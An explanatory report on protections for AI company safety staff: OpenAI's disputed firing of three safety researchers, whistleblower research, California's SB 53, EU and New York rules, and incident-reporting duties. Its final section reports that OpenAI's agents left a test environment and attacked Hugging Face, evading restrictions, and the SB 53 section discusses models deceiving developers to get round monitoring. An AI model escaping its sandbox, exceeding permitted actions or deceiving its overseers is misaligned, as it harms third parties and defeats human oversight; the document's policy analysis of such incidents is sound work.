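Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. OpenAI gave no further details of what the three fired safety team members had done, and it did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

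Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it fired him because of the way he had communicated with METR. OpenAI's head of safety said the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues add that OpenAI was still writing the rules for this unprecedented investigation while it was under way, and that he tried to follow the rules as they stood.

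OpenAI may have objected to particular things Korbak told METR, or to how he sent them, without objecting to the investigation itself. In that case both accounts could be largely true. Comparing a dated list of what he shared with the rules in force on each date would show whether he broke one.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which partly means ensuring that people and software can still follow a model's written reasoning. He says he coordinated with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The letter does not include the reason OpenAI gave him. He acknowledges sharing material outside the company, so the dispute is over whether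 he had permission and whether he removed enough sensitive detail.

Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to access it for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. Messages from both accounts appeared together in her inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

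Her account is the easiest to check, because IT requests and email logs have dates and times. If those records support her account, the incident alone would be a weak reason to fire someone, though OpenAI may have had other reasons it has not disclosed.

The researchers also deny being the source for a September article in The Information, a technology news site, about a technique behind Astra that could make models harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI never raised it with them.

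They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They also asked it to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Whichever side is right about the firings, researchers could follow clear written rules with confidence, and OpenAI could show exactly which rule someone had broken.

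### Phone checks and a letter from Congress

Later press reports gave a more specific explanation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The newspaper adds that police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. OpenAI therefore had recent reason to worry about leaks, but nothing published connects the three researchers to that case.

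Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones. The company reportedly found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, were set to delete messages automatically. The three OpenAI researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. It is unclear how OpenAI got access to the phones or whether the researchers freely agreed.

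Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people use them for privacy. Suppose OpenAI put the chance that a given researcher had leaked something at 10% before checking the phones. If 80% of leakers and 40% of other safety researchers use disappearing messages, finding the setting turned on would raise that chance to only about 18%. The setting also deletes messages that might have cleared the researchers.

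However, it might have broken a rule even if nobody leaked anything. OpenAI's policy lists using unapproved communication channels and failing to keep records that the company must preserve for legal reasons as examples of misconduct. If the company had told staff to keep messages about the Hugging Face breach because of Alabama's subpoena, automatic deletion would have been a serious problem. OpenAI has not publicly said that this was the reason.

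The policy protects reports to "outside authorities", such as regulators and Congress, but METR and Redwood are private organisations. So an employee needs OpenAI's permission to discuss a model's weaknesses with them, even though they may be best able to understand the problem.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firings. They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place, though the company had announced six days earlier that training had resumed.

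The letter contains 11 sets of questions. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. That answer could be especially useful, because the firings would look more like retaliation if OpenAI had overlooked similar breaches by product staff, and its explanation would be more convincing if it had fired them too.

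The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which does not quite match the researchers' own account. Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI had given them the work or supported it, and that the company punished them for ordinary cooperation with outsiders, not for revealing a secret danger.

In September Congressman Greg Casar's office, dissatisfied with OpenAI's response to an earlier letter, published follow-up letters telling both OpenAI and Anthropic that their unwillingness to provide information was "deeply concerning". The October letter added that OpenAI's reply of 31 August had not mentioned the two employees who had warned executives about monitoring. The deadline for answering was 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. A letter from individual members of Congress, unlike a subpoena, does not oblige a company to answer.

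The public still doesn't know which rule each researcher broke, if any, or what information left the company, so it's impossible to say whether OpenAI punished anyone for raising a safety concern. Even if the firings were justified, colleagues might become more cautious because they don't know what to avoid doing. Wang said the message to those who remained was that they "could be next, without being told why".

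### What research on whistleblowers found

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Of the employee whistleblowers who were named, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

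The 82% figure describes people who became publicly known for exposing a fraud. Someone who raised a problem with a manager and saw it fixed would not be in the sample. The figure therefore does not apply to a tester who uses an internal channel, but a tester who takes a dispute to the newspapers under their own name may face a high risk.

Internal reports can also lead to retaliation. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and concludes that raising a concern internally may increase an employee's risk. The figure doesn't establish that, because most people who raise concerns do so internally. Suppose 950 of 1,000 whistleblowers report internally and 50 report externally, and 90 of the first group and 10 of the second suffer retaliation. Internal reports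 would then account for 90% of the cases, even though the risk is about 9% for people who report internally and 20% for those who report externally.

The closest evidence on AI companies is AIWI's review of six named whistleblowers at AI and other technology companies, including Kokotajlo and Shane Jones of Microsoft. All six tried internal channels first, and in every case the company later made some change. One still works for the company they complained about, and three founded organisations of their own. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed. AIWI chose these six cases from more than 70, so they don't show how often whistleblowers succeed.

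AIWI also collected 16 cases in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. In one, insiders said that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could search internal messages, emails and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare news stories based on leaks with company records and find which employees had access to the leaked information. A company has good reason to look for people who leak trade secrets, but the same tool could identify someone who told a reporter about a suppressed finding. AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm these accounts.

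Surveys would give a better idea of how many employees keep quiet. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies, but it has a stake in the answer because it campaigns for companies to publish those policies. Some staff are clearly willing to take a position, since the three dismissed researchers write that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". But signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the only tester to dispute a rating.

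Companies may benefit when employees speak up. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch studied American public companies using records from a large provider of internal reporting systems. Companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. In a 2018 summary for Harvard Business Review, they estimated that a company one standard deviation higher in its use of the system had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

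This is a correlation, and well-run companies may be better at both encouraging reports and avoiding lawsuits. The data also concern ordinary business problems rather than dangerous AI models. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a company with few hotline reports has few problems. If OpenAI's Integrity Line received two safety concerns one year and twenty the next, staff might have become more worried, or more confident that someone would listen.

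### Whether to leave or stay

Some safety staff have decided they can do more good outside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could lead to human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees at all the leading developers to leave. He published it on 8 October, the same day the three former OpenAI employees published their letter.

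Employees who resign can speak more freely, though some, like Kokotajlo, are still bound by confidentiality agreements. The company also loses their skills and, if they are respected safety researchers, the reassurance they give customers and regulators. Amodei's account of recruits who chose Anthropic for its safety practices suggests that companies notice when such people go elsewhere. But a single resignation may have little effect if the company can quickly hire someone less likely to object.

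Employees who stay keep their access to test results and can raise a problem before launch. Suppose ten testers see a severe finding and each has an independent 20% chance of pressing it with senior managers. The chance that at least one does is about 89%. If five of them leave, that chance falls to 67% if the company doesn't replace them, or to about 75% if it hires five replacements who each have only a 5% chance of pressing the finding.

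These figures matter only if managers act on the concerns that reach them. If they act on half, the departure of five testers without replacements lowers the chance of a fix from about 45% to 34%. If they act on one in twenty, the chance falls only from about 4.5% to 3.4%, and the five testers might easily achieve more by speaking freely in public. Bengio's advice is therefore more persuasive for a company whose managers have repeatedly ignored warnings than for one that has cancelled a release because of its testers' findings, and OpenAI has a record of both.

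Some employees speak publicly about AI risks and stay at their companies. Neel Nanda signed the "Right to Warn" letter under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, where he still leads a research team. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk. Both spoke about general dangers, which is probably safer than contradicting an employer about a particular product.

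Others have changed companies, including William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two former OpenAI employees who signed the letter and later joined Anthropic. The option to move gives safety staff some bargaining power even if most never use it, because a manager who expects testers to leave over a buried finding has a reason to take the finding seriously. The threat is weaker if every large developer treats such findings the same way, so leaving all of them at once, as Bengio has called for, would put more pressure on the industry than moving from one to another.

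## Whistleblower law for AI company staff

An employee who stays at a company and presses a safety concern may have some legal protection. If a report of wrongdoing or danger counts as a protected disclosure, the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. Most American whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, but a company can release a dangerous AI model without breaking any law. In 2024, the "Right to Warn" signatories complained that ordinary protections did not help them for this reason.

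*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. Private-sector workers depend on federal laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against shareholders, and on state laws, most of which protect only reports of legal violations.

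California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a legal violation, either to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company. If a model completed a harmful task in 6 of 200 attempts but no law forbids its release, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who reports the danger.

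### What SB 53 adds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), a law on frontier models, partly fills this gap. It protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also protects them when they report violations of SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, safety reports and incidents.

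These protections apply to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. A tester who probes models for help with biological weapons would probably qualify. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, concludes that the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court could limit it to the team handling catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

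Employees outside the definition can still use section 1102.5 to report a violation of SB 53, which turned several voluntary practices into legal duties. For example, before 2026 a large developer's safety framework was a voluntary commitment. Ignoring it is now illegal, and any of the developer's employees in California can report the violation to the government with legal protection.

A report about danger alone has to meet a high standard. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, with its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

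- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The employee does not have to be right about the danger. But a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a danger, and neither does information that anyone can find in a similar form from a source other than another AI model of this type.

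Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress.

Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous reports and update the sender every month on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for handling safety concerns, so the monthly update is an improvement for reports that qualify. The quarterly rule also lets a warning reach the board without passing through managers who might soften it.

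SB 53's anonymous reporting channel has two weaknesses, according to LawAI. The law does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who sent a report. It also lets employees use the channel if they act in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. An employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause could therefore be identified and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliates.

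If a dispute under SB 53 reaches court, the employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. If a judge thought it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway, the company would meet the ordinary civil standard but would probably lose under SB 53.

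An employee who wins a lawsuit can recover legal fees. The court can also issue a temporary order, for example to stop a dismissal, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. An appeal does not suspend the order. Fines are a much weaker deterrent than damages from the employee's lawsuit, which could be far larger. LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53.

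### Europe, New York and Congress

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group of people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. LawAI considers SB 53's lack of protection for relatives a particular weakness because spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

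Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects staff only if they report a suspected breach, which includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so mishandling a dangerous finding could be a breach. Staff may report inside the company or go directly to the authorities. If their employer then penalizes them, it must prove that it had good reasons other than the report.

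The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It lets people report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. A tester in San Francisco can use the tool too, but the EU's whistleblower directive works through the employment laws of EU countries, so it may offer little help against dismissal by an American employer.

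New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower protections, so staff there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is broader than California's. It covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. A tester in a New York office may therefore have better protection for reporting a dangerous but lawful model than a colleague in California.

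Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and a companion bill followed in the House. The Senate bill went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and 22 organisations urged the committee's chairman to support it, according to Grassley's office (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential legislation. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Neither the bills nor the amendment had become law when they wrote in August.

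The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide who report a violation of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger, to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), successful claimants could get their jobs back, with double back pay and interest. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure, or use a clause signed in advance to force the dispute into private arbitration.

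Gitau and colleagues support the bill but criticise the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", because an employee might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company's response to it was inadequate. In the invented example, the company could call its new filter an appropriate response even though nobody had tested it. The tester would then have to show that the filter was inadequate, possibly without access to it.

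A different federal law could take protections away. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and some members of Congress want to override state AI laws. In a letter opposing this, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups warned that employees could again be fired for reporting dangerous but lawful practices.

### Three ways to report the same finding

Suppose the tester who found 6 successes in 200 attempts works in California for a large developer and is a covered employee. A manager has lowered the rating to "medium" because of the untested filter, and the launch is nine days away.

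The tester's position depends first on what the harmful task was. If the model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon, an estimate of 300 successes a day could support a reasonable belief in a catastrophic risk. If it helped people write scam messages, SB 53 would not cover the danger, because humans would be directing the crime. Even at $5,000 per success, or $1.5 million a day, victims' losses would take almost two years to reach $1 billion and would come from many separate incidents. The rest of this example assumes the biological task.

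If the tester emails a board member, they may not be protected. An outside director is not an employee, and a court would have to decide whether one director counts as "a person with authority over" a tester. Reporting to the tester's manager, the chief executive or the anonymous channel would be safer, but the company might take up to three months to share an anonymous report with directors, long after the launch.

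California's attorney general is on SB 53's list, so the tester can report the finding there without telling the company first. But SB 53 would not protect a report about danger alone to another state's attorney general, such as Alabama's, who is not on the list. If the company also broke SB 53, for example by publishing a misleading statement about the risk, section 1102.5 would protect a report of that violation to any government agency. It is less clear whether California's attorney general could act before launch. LawAI points out that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law.

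If the tester sends the transcripts to an independent group such as METR, neither California law protects the disclosure. Unless the company gave permission, it can treat the disclosure as a breach of confidentiality.

| Who receives the finding | SB 53, if the model is dangerous but lawful | Section 1102.5, if the company broke SB 53 | Federal bill, if passed as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside board director | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
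| A state attorney general | Protected in California only | Protected | Not on the list of recipients |
| An independent safety group | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

### The October dismissals under SB 53

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 worked on AI safety, so they would have a good argument that they were covered employees under this law. It is harder to say which of their communications, if any, were protected disclosures.

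Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR. METR is not on SB 53's list, so those conversations would not qualify even if they were part of his job. OpenAI's permission could still be evidence about whether its stated reason was genuine. Balesni says he kept his managers informed and worked with board members and senior executives. Reports to managers could count, but he would need to identify one that described a violation or a catastrophic danger. Wang's account of accidentally opening an executive's email does not describe a disclosure, so she would need to point to a separate report.

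The researchers would then have to show that a protected report contributed to their firing. Their open letter cannot be that report, because they published it after OpenAI had fired them. If they showed this, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

According to the Associated Press, the three feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. A judge deciding on a temporary order under SB 53 would have to consider this sort of effect.

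A lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI concerns a dismissal from before SB 53 took effect. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says he repeatedly complained that the company was neglecting safety while developing its chatbot Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), xAI dismissed him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety. Kim sued in June 2026, three days before the planned stock market debut of SpaceX, xAI's parent company. He now runs a think tank on AI safety, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026).

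Kim's claims are allegations, and the timing of a dismissal does not prove its cause. The law firm page *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* discusses the case under section 1102.5. Under that section, Kim would have to show that he reasonably believed xAI was breaking a law, not just that he sincerely thought Grok was dangerous.

In his November lawsuit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General quotes a warning from current and former employees about a possible catastrophic loss of control. Insiders' statements can therefore help a government case even when it is not about how the company treated them.

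### Is the danger threshold too high?

LawAI argues that SB 53's catastrophic threshold will discourage people from reporting, because nobody can confidently calculate the harm from a new kind of AI risk. Read literally, the law would protect someone who warned of 51 deaths but not someone who warned of 49. It also leaves out other serious problems. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason, child safety concerns would rarely meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

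A high threshold keeps ordinary product complaints away from an office that may have few AI experts, but federal experience suggests that a lower one is workable. For decades, the law has protected government employees who report substantial and specific dangers, and courts have not required them to predict a catastrophe. Sayidali and colleagues want the same standard for AI staff.

Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* suggests that the federal bill would have covered concerns such as those about OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o. It might still be difficult to prove that the bill applied, because a week of testing broke no obvious federal law and OpenAI could argue that the model, which it rated "medium" risk, posed no substantial danger.

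### Contractors and outside evaluators

SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect employees but not contractors, although AI companies often use contractors for red teaming. LawAI thinks contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as employees. That argument would be much weaker for a specialist hired for three weeks before a launch.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at public companies, shows how much such definitions can matter. Gitau and colleagues write that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later ruled that the act also covered employees of a public company's contractors.

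Outside evaluators are in a similar position. They may see an AI company publish only its favourable results, but they don't work for that company. The federal bill would cover individual contractors but probably not employees of an evaluation organisation. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who gets access to a private AI system under a written agreement. That could help an evaluator whose employer punished them under pressure from an AI company, but it would not necessarily stop the company from choosing a more lenient evaluator next time.

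### Secrecy, the press and false reports

SB 53 does not explicitly protect someone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent. This may remove an effective way of getting a company to act, as Microsoft's quick changes after Shane Jones published his letters suggest.

Companies have good reasons to resist a general right to publish. A detailed account of how to get dangerous help from a model could assist criminals, and it can't be withdrawn once published. The EU directive offers a compromise by protecting people who go public after the authorities have failed to act in time, normally within three months, or who reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Gitau and colleagues want a similar exception in the federal bill.

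Reports to the government are easier to protect. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and the attorney general must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before sharing them with other parts of government. These rules reduce the risk of a leak but also keep the evidence from the outside experts best able to assess it. The attorney general could hire such experts under confidentiality agreements, so that they could examine a finding without the tester having to choose between reporting to an official and reporting to METR.

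Some reports will be wrong, and a few may be dishonest. In the earlier example of a cautious red team, only 19% of the findings it flagged as severe were severe. A law that protected only correct reports would leave honest testers exposed to retaliation for reporting the other 81%, and testers could not know in advance which reports would be protected. This is the main argument for requiring reasonable belief instead of proof. An employee who invents a danger has no reasonable belief in it, so SB 53 does not protect them.

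A harder case is an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work and reports a plausible danger first. The company would then need strong evidence that it had other reasons for the dismissal. Gitau and colleagues would go further than SB 53 and have courts presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the company proved otherwise. This would help honest employees whose managers don't put their motives in writing, but it would also make tactical reports more useful. Companies can protect themselves by recording performance problems when they arise, and SB 53 still lets them discipline staff for unrelated conduct.

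### Paying whistleblowers

Protection from retaliation is meant to restore what an employee has lost, but some American laws also pay people for useful information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money collected in a case where penalties exceed $1 million. By September 2024, it had awarded more than $2.2 billion, including almost $279 million to one person.

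The older False Claims Act rewards people who expose fraud against the government. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* calculates that whistleblowers' tips led to about 70% of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. The firm represents whistleblowers, and the government might have discovered some of those frauds anyway. But Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found signs that rewards work in their study of corporate fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where such rewards are common, compared with 14% in other industries.

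Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers rewards. If California adopted the SEC's range of 10% to 30%, the reward from a single maximum penalty of $1 million would be $100,000 to $300,000, far less than the $1.7 million or more in equity that Kokotajlo expected to lose when he left OpenAI. Gitau and colleagues propose fines for retaliation of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $200 million, and the same percentages would give a reward of $20 million to $60 million.

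Rewards that large could tempt an employee to wait for a problem to get worse, or to bypass colleagues who could fix it quickly. The SEC tries to limit this by giving credit for reporting internally first. Rewards also depend on a violation that leads to a penalty, so a tester who found something dangerous but lawful would receive nothing.

Some AI staff may still be covered by existing law. National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that employees can use the SEC's rules when a public or registered company breaks securities law in developing or marketing its technology, or in seeking investors. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have both been preparing to go public. If either told investors that its models had passed safety tests they had failed, a tester who knew the results could report possible securities fraud, even if releasing the models broke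 no AI law.

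## Legal duties to report AI incidents

Incident reporting laws require a company to tell a government body when a model causes certain kinds of harm or, in a few cases, comes close to it. Whistleblower laws, by contrast, help only if an employee is willing to speak up. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both began requiring incident reports in 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. Under all three laws, a dangerous test result before release usually doesn't count as an incident.

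### What counts as an incident

SB 53, as passed by the California Legislature, requires companies to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
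- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

The fourth form does not apply if the deception happens in a test designed to elicit it.

New York's legislature first passed a broader definition of a reportable incident. It included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of a company's controls, provided that the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 brought key definitions closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The insurance publisher IRMI reproduces the amended wording on loss of control and deception, which matches California's.

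The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the act, sets specific deadlines.

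| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm | The same four kinds | Death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment |
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
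| To whom | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
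| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary | The duty is to tell the state office, not the public | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

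SB 53's penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. New York also requires all frontier developers to report, according to the law firm Davis Polk, but the enforcement powers the firm describes are against large developers.

A report to California can also be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. It does not have to include transcripts, earlier warnings or the names of the people who approved the test.

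### The 6 successes in 200 attempts

Suppose the harmful task in the invented example is giving expert-level help with making a chemical weapon. Before release, a red team gets the model to complete it in 6 of 200 attempts. Nobody has been hurt, and a model that does what a tester asks is not deceiving its developer, so the company has no incident to report in California, New York or the EU.

The model then goes on sale with an untested filter, and one user's successful attempt leaves a neighbour seriously ill. The EU duty now applies, because one person's injury is enough and the model's contribution can be indirect. One injury is far below California's catastrophic threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the company has not lost control of the model, since the model did what the user wanted.

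| What happens | California and New York | EU, for a company that signed the code |
|---|---|---|
| Red team succeeds 6 times in 200 before release | No incident report | No incident report |
| One person becomes seriously ill after release | No incident report | Report within 15 days, or 10 if the person dies |
| A single attack seriously injures 60 people | Report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Report within 15 days, or 10 if anyone dies |

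The American threshold counts the victims of a single incident, so small harms from separate incidents don't trigger a report, however many there are. If one success in 10,000 led to a serious injury, 300 successes a day would seriously injure about 11 people a year, and California might receive no reports about any of them.

People could dispute whether SB 53 requires a report even for the attack on 60 people, because the law has an exclusion for publicly available information. A reviewer who lowered the original rating because the answer "adds nothing to a search engine" could conclude for the same reason that the company need not report the attack.

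Regulators can learn about a finding before anyone is hurt, but only through means other than incident reports. Companies that sign the EU code must send the AI Office a report on a model's serious risks and safeguards around the time of its release. In California, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The 6 successes might not appear in such a summary, because they concern what customers could do with the model.

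*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies another problem with such duties. If the law requires a company to share its risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for them, the company can reduce what it has to share by assessing less.

### The company decides first

A developer usually learns of an event before any official does, so it decides first whether the event meets the legal definition. This raises the same problem as severity ratings. A manager who could rate an incident "medium" instead of "high" must also judge whether a risk has "materially" increased or an injury is "serious". SB 53 does not require the company to record why it decided against reporting, so an official may have nothing to review if the company never reports.

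Members of the public can submit reports confidentially through the state's portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The victim of an AI agent's attack could therefore file one. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

It also matters when the deadline starts. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), which predates New York's final amendments, describes that state's 72 hours as starting from a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This standard gives a company less excuse to wait for certainty. Neither test helps much if a developer monitors poorly, because it will discover fewer incidents and discover them later.

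### Did the Hugging Face breach have to be reported?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked another company. The breach was the first major test of SB 53's definition. Arnold and Llerena concluded that month that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Nobody had died or been injured, which ruled out the first and third kinds of incident, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which ruled out the second.

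That left deception, which has several conditions. The agents had evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but in July it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, and the broadcaster KQED noted that the models were told to hack but not to leave the test environment, so the test was not obviously "designed to elicit" an escape. Arnold and Llerena thought a materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the financial harm was limited and any link to a future catastrophe was remote.

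The state agreed that the breach did not have to be reported. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An office spokesperson later said that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

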